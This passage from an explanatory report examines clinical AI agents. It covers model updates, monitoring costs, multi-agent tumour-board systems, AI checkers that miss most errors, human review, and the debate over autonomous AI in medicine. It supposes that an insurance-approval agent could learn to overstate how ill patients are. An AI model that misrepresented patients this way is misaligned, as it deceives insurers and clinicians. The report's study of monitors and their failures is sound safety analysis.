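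These studies all evaluated models on answering questions or processing text. None measured whether an agent ordered different tests or sent different messages after an update. Such changes seem likely because the model chooses each step, but this is an inference.

### Why one approval is not enough

A hospital approves an agent with a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, stored notes and patients. If the hospital tests the agent with no stored notes, it tests the agent only as it will be on its first day of use. After a year, the agent may have 50,000 notes, many of them written by a model that the vendor has since replaced.

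Errors are also harder to investigate when an agent's memory changes. Dinc and Ardic point out in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* that continuous adaptation without oversight can make results harder to reproduce and complicate accountability. If an agent makes a wrong decision in March and investigators rerun the case in June, the agent may get it right because its stored notes have changed. To reproduce the error, they would need a copy of the notes as they were in March, along with the exact versions of the model and instructions.

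### What monitoring costs

Suppose harmful errors occur in 1% of the potassium agent's cases and an update doubles the rate to 2%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If it already knows the old rate p<sub>0</sub> and wants to detect a new rate p<sub>1</sub>, the number of cases to review is roughly

n = [1.96√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

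This gives about 980 cases for a rise from 1% to 2%. The table is based on five minutes per review and 20 cases reviewed a day.

| Rise in harmful errors | Cases to review | Reviewers' time | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 90 | 8 hours | 5 days |
| 1% to 2% | 980 | 82 hours | 7 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,900 | 825 hours | 16 months |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 99,000 | 8,250 hours | Over 13 years |

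Monitoring can therefore catch a disaster quickly, and it can catch a doubling of common errors at a tolerable cost. It is nearly useless for rare harms, because the vendor will probably have replaced the model again before the hospital can tell whether it causes them.

An agent that handles 200 results a day will handle 9,800 in those seven weeks, and the higher error rate will cause about 98 extra harmful errors. Reviewing every case would cut the delay to five days and the extra errors to about ten, but it would take nearly 17 hours of staff time a day, which could use up much of what the agent saves.

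These figures are optimistic. A hospital that doesn't know the old error rate needs about 2,300 cases from before the update and another 2,300 from after it. The formula also assumes that reviewers spot every error, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would miss the damaged sample. Finally, it assumes that staff run the test only once. If they run it every week, they will get more false alarms unless they set a stricter threshold.

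The hospital can keep a few hundred old cases with agreed answers and run them through each new version before it goes live. This takes little staff time once the answers exist and should reveal gross failures, but old cases can't reveal a change in the patients or the laboratory.

Dinc and Ardic also suggest tracking how often clinicians override the system and whether its pattern of actions becomes abnormal. If the potassium agent usually orders 30 repeat tests a day and orders 50 on the morning after an update, staff can see that something has changed without opening a patient's chart. But the daily count would look normal if the agent ordered 30 tests for the wrong patients.

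## Several agents working together

In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work or information to one another. Hospitals have too few staff to review all of an agent's cases, so they may use a second agent to check the first. Developers also split long jobs between agents so that each one needs fewer tools and less text in its context.

In a common arrangement, a supervising agent receives the task, assigns parts of it to narrower agents and combines their answers. The supervisor calls the other agents much as it would call a tool, and the harness starts each one with its own instructions and permissions. The supervisor cannot tell what a narrower agent left out unless it has access to the chart. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* that 36% of clinical multi-agent studies used a supervisor. In 45%, the agents worked in a pipeline,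 each handing its output to the next, and in 9% several agents did the same task and voted.

### Oxford's system for cancer meetings

In Britain, radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists plan most cancer treatment at meetings called tumour boards. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) cites a Cancer Research UK review that found teams often have less than two minutes per patient and postpone 7% of cases because information is missing.

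TrustedMDT, which the oncologist Andrew Soltan designed at Oxford, prepares cases for these meetings. One agent summarises the patient's record, a second works out the cancer's stage, and a third drafts a treatment plan from professional guidelines. Each has its own sub-agents. The system runs inside Microsoft Teams and uses Microsoft's software for coordinating agents. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft rolls out agentic AI orchestrator, begins with cancer care*, that software comes with ready-made agents for radiology, pathology and staging, so other hospitals could build something similar.

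In the first phase of the TrustedMDT pilot, the developers compare the system's output with experts' decisions on anonymous cases. In the second, Oxford clinicians use it in simulated meetings. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby describe it as being piloted in tumour boards, which makes it sound further along than it is. Oxford University Hospitals' register lists the study as *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*. The University of Oxford says that Microsoft helps pay for computing but has no part in designing or running the pilot, and that the system needs further studies before anyone could call it safe enough for clinical practice.

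Soltan, Patel and Sharma published the TrustedMDT protocol in November 2025, in *The TrustedMDT multi-agent AI copilot for tumour boards*, but no results seem to have followed. TrustedMDT is a good example of how such systems are built, but it is not yet evidence that they work.

### How one wrong detail reaches the plan

Suppose a surgeon removes a man's colon cancer along with 14 lymph nodes. The pathologist first reports no cancer in the nodes, but issues a correction a week later because one of them does contain cancer.

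The summarising agent takes its figure from the first report and writes "0 of 14 nodes". The staging agent applies the rules correctly to that figure and returns stage II, when the cancer is stage III. The planning agent then follows the guidelines for stage II, which often recommend follow-up alone, and leaves out the chemotherapy that guidelines normally recommend for stage III. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the team receives a summary, a stage and a plan that all agree. They look like three separate pieces of evidence, although all three depend on one outdated report.

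The pathologist at the meeting might notice the mistake if two minutes is enough time. Soltan says TrustedMDT has to cross-check its work against the patient's history. This would help if the planning agent went back to the pathology reports and found the correction, but not if it checked only the summary, where it would find no discrepancy.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes this as a general problem, because an agent may accept another agent's incorrect output as valid input. It cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

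Many tests of AI for tumour boards could not detect the lymph node error. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a paper on breast cancer meetings, points out that existing studies mostly use structured referral letters or curated case summaries. The person who prepared those documents had already done the step that went wrong here.

### A second agent as a check

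Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases, and a checking agent misses 20% of those errors. In 1,000 cases there would be 50 errors, and 10 of them would get through, or 1% of all cases. But if both agents run on the same model, whatever misled the first is likely to mislead the second. If the checker misses 70% of the first agent's errors, 35 get through, or 3.5%. In general:

P(error gets through) = P(first agent errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the first agent erred)

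Staff can easily measure the wrong miss rate. If they test the checker on errors they invented, they might find that it misses 20% of them, when it would miss 70% of the errors the first agent makes. Adding more checkers may not help either. A second independent checker would cut the 1% to 0.2%, but another copy of the same model might miss the same 35 cases.

Developers often use the same model for every agent. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025) describes a cancer system that uses Qwen-3 32B for its text, radiology and laboratory agents and for the central agent that combines their findings.

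The most relevant clinical test is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Agents running on six models wrote radiology documents, including drafts for tumour boards. In almost half of the tasks, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

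| Safeguards before each entry | Runs with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, fixed rules and an AI checker | 13.2% |

The AI checker therefore missed about 80% of the serious-error runs that remained after the rules, compared with 70% in the example. It had access to every document the agent could read, so it did not lack information. The agents had also usually opened the misleading document, whether or not they went on to make an error. When agents failed, it was mostly because they misjudged what they had read. About two-thirds of the actions the safeguards blocked would not have caused an error.

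A shared model can't be the whole explanation, because the checker ran on a different model from five of the six agents. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced a checker that shared the agent's model with one that didn't, the rate of serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of almost 6. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether a checker works better when its model differs from the agent's.

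Fixed rules at least don't share a model's tendency to miss certain errors. One of the Charité rules checks whether a cited source is current. That rule would probably have caught the lymph node error if the summary had cited the first report. But rules catch only the errors somebody anticipated, and their average effect in this study was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

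Most of the direct evidence comes from outside medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that buys the two best models on the market may therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

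*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But some of that correlation would appear between any competent forecasters, because an unforeseeable event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, leading models from the same three companies checked other agents' work, and their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. This task is closer to what a checker would do in a hospital than a multiple-choice exam is, but the study compared checkers with one another, not with the agents they checked. A checker from another company is probably the better choice, but its miss rate still has to be measured on the first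 agent's real errors.

### Whether several agents do better than one

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) compared 8 single-agent systems with 26 multi-agent ones on the records of real patients with abdominal pain. The multi-agent systems were better at choosing tests and interpreting laboratory values, but they won only 52.9% of comparisons on diagnosis, close to an even split.

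Bedi and colleagues also built a system that used the best-performing model for each step. Its diagnostic accuracy was 67.7%, against 77.4% for a top multi-agent system, and it beat only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems. Its diagnosing agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had scored 78% when it did every step itself, on a different half of the cases. Apparently the model did worse with evidence that other models had gathered. The models are old now, but a hospital that buys the best summarising agent from one vendor and the best staging agent from another probably still has to test the two together.

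Using several agents can also improve the answers while making the reasoning behind them less reliable. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) compared a single agent with a panel, a debate and a layered system, using the same model for every agent within a system. The multi-agent systems scored higher in 23 of 36 comparisons. Hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims in the written reasoning, clearly fell in four comparisons and clearly rose in eight, with no clear difference in the rest. All four decreases came from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. A higher-scoring system could therefore be worse for clinicians who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

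Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference in the main tests. Changing only the model behind the final agent, which combines the others' work, mattered more. In one test, switching that agent to GPT-5.4-mini cut the share of claims contradicted by medical references from about 9% to 4%. Jang and colleagues used fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off, so frontier models may behave differently.

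Yi and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that single-agent radiology systems hallucinated in 8–15% of outputs, and that combining cross-checking between agents with retrieval of source documents brought the rate close to zero in controlled experiments. It isn't clear how much each method contributed to the improvement. The tests also used synthetic or curated cases.

The most encouraging results for tumour boards come from *OMGs* (2026), a multi-agent system for ovarian tumours. Its recommendations received an average rating of 4.45, against 4.53 for expert boards, and in a prospective study of 59 patients they largely agreed with routine decisions. Such a system could be valuable in a hospital with no expert board. But these results don't show that patients do better or that several agents outperform one. A lung cancer system did much worse. The ASCO Post's *AI-Driven Multiagent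 System for Guiding First-Line Immunotherapy for NSCLC* reports that it used its tools correctly in only 56% of cases and that 6% of its statements were harmful.

### When the other agent belongs to an insurer

Prior authorisation could involve agents with different owners. A hospital's agent would read the insurer's criteria, collect the supporting notes and send a request. The insurer's agent would compare the request with the policy and approve it, refuse it or ask for more information.

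The insurer's agent would be a poor check on the hospital's. It would receive only what the hospital sent, so a request based on the wrong cancer stage could satisfy every criterion. The two agents might also interpret the same policy differently. If it requires that "conservative treatment has failed", one agent might accept two weeks of painkillers while the other expects six weeks of physiotherapy. They could exchange dozens of messages in a few minutes, but each organisation would log only its own agent's reasoning, so neither could see why the other side kept refusing. If the hospital's agent stored the wording of successful requests in its memory, it could gradually begin to overstate how ill patients are.

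Negotiation between a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent is a plausible next step, but the case for it is mostly inference, and these sources don't show that it is established practice. PYMNTS's *Healthcare AI Agents Help Patients Get Care Faster* names insurance approval as one of three main problems to which health-care organisations are applying agents, and MUSC Health's agents already complete many of its approval requests without staff. MUSC's figures don't show whether a person, a fixed set of rules or another agent handled those requests at the insurer. χ-Bench covers both the hospital's and the insurer's work, but only in simulation.

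AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a report from a Royal College of Radiologists conference, gives one reason it may take a while. Rowland Illing, chief medical officer of Amazon Web Services, said agents need a shared, machine-readable definition of an institution's terms and data. Without one, they interpret the same clinical concept differently even between departments, which is why deployments so far are mostly within single organisations. His company sells cloud services to such organisations, but his explanation fits the difficulty with "conservative treatment".

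### Harm from systems that are each low-risk

Some critics of current rules, including a participant at the New York summit, argue that a set of systems can cause serious harm even if none of them is high-risk alone. Suppose the potassium agent books a repeat test for the woman whose reading was 5.9. A scheduling agent moves the test back ten days because the booking is marked routine and the clinic is full. A messaging agent, set up to limit how many texts patients get, holds the notice of the new date for a weekly digest. She comes on the old date and staff send her home. She then misses the new date, and another agent closes the booking as a missed appointment. She has now gone weeks without a repeat test, which could be dangerous if her potassium really was 5.9. Yet every agent followed its instructions, and a reviewer who examined any of them alone would have found little to worry about.

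Small harms can also add up when the agents don't interact. If a patient's care passes through ten agents and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a harmful delay, about 9.6% of patients will have at least one such delay. A committee that reviews the agents separately and accepts a 1% risk each time accepts this combined risk without discussing it.

Hospitals are not well placed to notice problems with their AI tools. Dhar and colleagues describe departments that buy and govern these tools separately, while executives struggle to find out which systems exist and how they affect safety. Dhar and colleagues work for a company that proposes a single platform as the remedy, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem, but their description is believable.

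Most deployments stay inside one organisation, which weakens part of this argument. A chain of errors from hospital to insurer to pharmacy is less likely for now, and one institution can usually obtain all the logs and switch off any of the agents. But the potassium patient's missed test involved only one hospital, so keeping agents in-house would not have prevented it. Hospitals can also have the same failure at the same time without their agents communicating. If hundreds of them use the same vendor's summarising agent and an update makes it overlook corrected pathology reports, the error will start at all of them in the same week.

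The argument still rests mainly on reasoning and invented cases like this one. That is enough to justify testing agents together when they act on the same patients, but not to justify treating every scheduling agent as a high-risk device. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs, far too many to review one by one, but most pairs never touch the same booking, message or order. A hospital could send an invented patient with a potassium level of 5.9 through all its live systems in a test copy of the record, and count the days until somebody repeats the blood test.

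## Review by clinicians: what it catches and what it misses

Hospitals mostly count on people to catch what permissions, fixed rules and checking software let through. Human review is any check of an agent's work by a person, before, during or after the action. The usual phrase, "a human in the loop", covers all of these, so it could describe a doctor who signs every order or a manager who reads a monthly report.

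### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | In the potassium example | What it can still prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A doctor signs the test, the message and the pause in the drug | Any of them, before they take effect | Errors that don't show in what the doctor reads |
| Review of exceptions | The agent passes on only the cases it marks as doubtful | Errors in the marked cases | Errors in cases that look routine to the agent |
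| Batch review | A nurse reads the day's cases at five o'clock | Tomorrow's needless blood test | Whatever took effect before five |
| Sampling audit | A doctor studies 20 full cases a week | Repeats of a common fault | Most individual errors |

In the case of the damaged blood sample, the doctor who approves the pause in spironolactone sees a potassium of 5.9 and a drug that explains it, and signs. Review of exceptions also misses the error, because the agent never requested the laboratory's comment and so wouldn't mark the case as doubtful. A nurse who reads the whole day's cases might notice twelve high results from one clinic and suspect the courier. A doctor who approves the cases one at a time would probably miss that pattern. An auditor who opens the full chart would find the comment, but perhaps three weeks after the patient stopped taking the drug.

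When a message can't be taken back, only approval in advance can reliably stop it, and the doctor still has to spot the problem. Problems are harder to spot with an agent than with a chatbot. Kantor describes the supervisor's job as governing a workflow, sometimes after the system's final output, rather than inspecting one answer. An approval screen could help by listing which parts of the chart the agent has and hasn't read.

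### What 200 checks a day cost

If the potassium agent takes 200 actions a day and a clinician spends 45 seconds checking each, the checking takes two and a half hours. If the agent instead handles 200 results a day and takes five actions for each, checking every action would take twelve and a half hours.

In forty-five seconds, a clinician can read a proposal and a drug list, but hardly has time to open the laboratory report and look for a comment. If a tenth of the 200 checks take five minutes each, the total rises from two and a half hours to almost four.

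The agent may still be worth having. If a nurse needs four minutes to follow up a result by hand, 200 results take more than thirteen hours. The danger is that the hospital counts all those hours as saved and gives nobody time to review the agent's work. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that the "rushed" nature of health care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in places with less money, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Those places may also have the strongest reasons to buy an agent.

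Reviewing also gets harder as the agent improves. Someone who checks 200 actions a day encounters four errors daily if the error rate is 2%, but only one every five days if it is 0.1%, after about a thousand correct actions. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair to make a doctor the check on an AI that was right the last 20 times.

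### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence is better. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite two sources for it in their July editorial. One is a systematic review in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow wrong advice in 6% of cases. The other is a randomised crossover study of the bias across levels of expertise, which is relevant to hospitals that might hope their senior doctors are immune.

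The review predates language models, so the advice came from older software that could not give fluent written arguments for it. The 6% also includes only cases where the advice made a decision worse. We would need to know how often the software corrected a wrong decision to judge whether it did more good than harm.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two newer experiments that deliberately used bad advice. In one, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to judge cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. This was still a predictive model, not a language model.

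Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Lahore, all of whom had first taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the model's six suggestions contained planted errors. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The model suggested ALS, a different disease, and cited an electrical muscle test whose results the doctors had never received.

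Doctors who received flawed advice on three cases averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was all accurate. If those three cases account for the whole gap, the first group scored about 23 points lower on each. All 44 doctors took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and the sample is small. But a doctor reading a confidently worded, well-written proposal from the potassium agent is in a similar position, and probably has less time.

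Doctors also have practical reasons to accept an AI tool's judgment. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a thyroid lump and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she is open to blame if the tool turns out to be right. The paper concludes that the clinician is not a reliable failsafe, and that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

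### Trusting it too little

Clinicians also often give AI output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists, presented by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI beat 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, yet AI assistance brought no average improvement because the radiologists underweighted its output. Rajpurkar calls this automation neglect.

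The radiologists did best with the AI when they were unsure and it was confident, and its advice made them worse when it was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure. This is a form of review by exception, and it depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy. An AI can be confident and wrong, as the potassium agent would have been about the damaged sample.

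Doctors seem to use more of the help when it comes from a language model. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a test with 70 American physicians. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion after their own, and 85% when the AI's opinion came first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly better than the assisted doctors, but it means that adding a doctor did not measurably improve on the AI's accuracy.

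In all these experiments, clinicians received advice while they were working on a case. They never reviewed a batch of actions that an agent had already completed, which hospitals will probably want them to do as the volume grows. The findings may still apply, but clinicians reviewing completed actions have an extra reason to approve them, because objecting means phoning a patient and undoing the action.

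### When review adds errors

Both kinds of mistake fit into one simple formula. Suppose an agent errs in a fraction e of cases. A reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, but also wrongly overrules a fraction f of the correct actions. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Take a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct actions:

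| Agent's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 2.5% |

This reviewer improves results only if the agent's error rate is above about 4%. Below that, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch (c), and automation neglect raises the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrule (f), so a hospital needs to know both numbers to tell whether its reviewers help. A low rate of overruling on its own could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading its output.

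The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. If reviewers mostly cause repeat blood tests when they wrongly overrule the agent, while the errors they catch would have been overdoses, review is worth having even with a very good agent. It makes more sense for reviewers to focus on checking the few actions that could kill someone than to spread their attention evenly over 200 bookings.

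### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch only the errors she has the skill to recognise, and that skill may fade if AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies, compared with 22.4% of those they later performed without AI.

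The drop of six percentage points is large and appeared within months, but the study was observational and compared different patients at different times. The mix of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have changed once staff could choose whether to use it. The study also concerned a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, so it is only indirect evidence about skills such as reading a chart or checking a drug dose.

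Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread, while later ones may have to supervise workflows without ever having built the underlying skills. He gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it differs from the Polish case, where the doctors already had the skill.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worries more broadly that people may lose the capacity to judge. A doctor who knows she is out of practice can ask for help or retrain, but one who has never had to decide whether a potassium result makes sense may not realise she lacks the skill. This would take many years to test, and by then it would be hard to find a comparison group.

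Hardly any doctor today could measure the potassium in a blood sample without a machine, and patients are no worse off. Losing a skill becomes a problem when a hospital still relies on it as a safeguard. To give staff some practice, a hospital could send them one potassium result in twenty without involving the agent. With 200 results a day, that would be ten cases, which would also show how the agent compares with people.

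### The argument for leaving doctors out

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in an August 2026 JAMA viewpoint that AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors or doctor–AI pairs. Their claim covers five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve everything will eventually harm patients.

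They need to show that AI beats doctors at these tasks, and that adding a doctor to a better AI makes it worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence. For the comparison with doctors, they cite these studies among others:

- Physicians who judged 159 simulated consultations preferred Google's system AMIE to human doctors. They rated it favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases, against 50% for the doctors.
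- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real-world cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors, at 19% lower cost per case. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial from 2023, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care.

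The insulin trial is the most relevant to agents because real patients changed their doses, but it is also the narrowest. Adjusting insulin is a repetitive task in which frequent blood sugar readings reveal mistakes quickly, so the trial is weak evidence about diagnosing chest pain. The Microsoft comparison is the least fair because it barred doctors from looking things up, which hospitals allow.

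An April 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the study compared a language model with attending physicians on 76 emergency cases, and reviewers judged the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, the model was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, a difference of 9 to 13 patients. The study tested only reasoning from text, and Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials.

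Emanuel and colleagues claim that doctors worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but significantly reduced performance when the AI was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctor–AI teams did no better than the AI alone. That finding is weaker than their claim that doctors make results worse, as is the result from the 70 American physicians.

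This evidence is still a serious problem for the assumption that a person plus a machine must beat either one alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that health informatics has long treated that assumption as its "fundamental theorem". Emanuel and colleagues explain the failures partly by loss of skill and partly by algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, so they may have a high f in the formula.

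Most of these experiments, however, are poor models of the review hospitals would want for agents, because the doctor receives advice and then makes the whole decision. That gives the doctor far more chances to spoil a good answer than if they could only veto irreversible actions.

### Interests and objections

Three of the four men who wrote the JAMA viewpoint have financial interests in the field. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, which is openly hostile to the viewpoint, lists their positions. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company. His father, Vinod, was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai. Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is a venture partner at an investment firm with health-care holdings. Baker-Butler is Emanuel's research assistant. The viewpoint is an opinion piece, although JAMA's press release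 called it a "peer-reviewed study".

These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't refute it. The commercial interests are also a little mixed. Khosla's later essay *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* argues against giving doctors the final say in every case, but it also discloses his stake in his son's company, which it describes as one where doctors supervise AI assistants. He would presumably profit from either approach.

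Emanuel and colleagues raise the most important objection themselves, which is that most of the evidence comes from simulations. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) has a table comparing doctors with AI, which includes the same warning that results on written cases do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

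The oncologist Vinay Prasad calls the central claim "absolutely possible" and is surprised that anyone would disagree. The physician Robert Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a doctor has to draw those facts out with questions. He had cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary.

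Emanuel and Baker-Butler object, fairly, that the laypeople in that study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One of them turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would be less likely to do. They also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment. The physicians could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse.

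This study is the best evidence in the dispute for AI without a doctor, but it has limits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, notes that the setting was a virtual urgent-care clinic with mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so even this clinic would have needed a doctor for about one patient in five. Busy physicians also may not have read the recommendations they had access to.

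The American Medical Association's main reply concerns the nature of medicine rather than simulations. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks. But medicine is not a collection of tasks." He told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The association also has an interest in the question, because it represents doctors.

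Whyte's reply concedes enough to leave the case for a clinician's signature rather weak for the work agents will probably do first, such as noticing a potassium of 5.9 and ordering another test. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes the AMA's new framework, which gives doctors duties such as keeping patients' trust and weighing competing risks. These duties matter a great deal when a frail patient has to choose between a drug that protects her heart and one less trip to the clinic, but much less when a potassium test needs repeating.

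### A trial that would decide it

To settle this dispute, a trial must compare the potassium agent acting alone with the same agent under review, as well as with usual care. A health system could randomly assign patients to the agent alone, to the agent with a clinician who approves each action, or to usual care. A fourth group could test Rajpurkar's proposal, with clinicians handling only the cases where the agent is unsure. The people who judge the outcomes should not know which group each patient was in.

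The trial should count harm to patients. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji cites medicine's decades of work on quality improvement as a reason for caution about the viewpoint. That field has traditionally separated how care is organised, what clinicians do and how patients fare. Diagnostic scores measure what clinicians do.

Suppose 1% of patients are seriously harmed when a clinician reviews the agent and 0.5% when the agent acts alone. The trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 200 patients a day, three groups would fill up in about ten weeks. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, each group would need about 47,000 patients and enrolment would take nearly two years.

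Few hospitals could let an agent change drugs unsupervised in a trial, and Emanuel and colleagues say that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in live care. But the trial group without review could start with actions that staff can reverse, such as repeat tests and bookings. Meanwhile, hospitals that already require signatures could measure c and f by having a second doctor re-examine a random sample of the actions that reviewers approved and every action they overruled.

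## How a hospital grants, limits and withdraws an agent's authority

Someone in the hospital must decide which of an agent's actions need a signature, and revise that decision when the evidence changes. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby ask hospitals to set up standing bodies for this, keep reviewing agents after launch, and negotiate stronger contracts. They also want professional associations to set competence requirements. The American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for clinical agents in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes it as one of the attempts by industry groups to manage agents without federal regulation.

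These proposals are easier to judge for a single agent, so suppose a heart failure clinic asks the hospital for the potassium agent.

### The request

If the clinic's manager asks only for "an AI agent to follow up potassium results", the request leaves out most of what the hospital has to decide. A useful request would name the tools the agent can call, the actions that would take effect without a signature, the patients it covers and the person responsible for it. It would also record how the clinic performs now, such as how many days usually pass before a repeat test. Without that record, nobody could tell later whether the agent helped.

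Hospitals differ in who receives such requests. *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel of executives, describes two arrangements. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a 25-person committee drawn from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and other areas. Intermountain has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams within each area aim to decide on each idea within 30 days.

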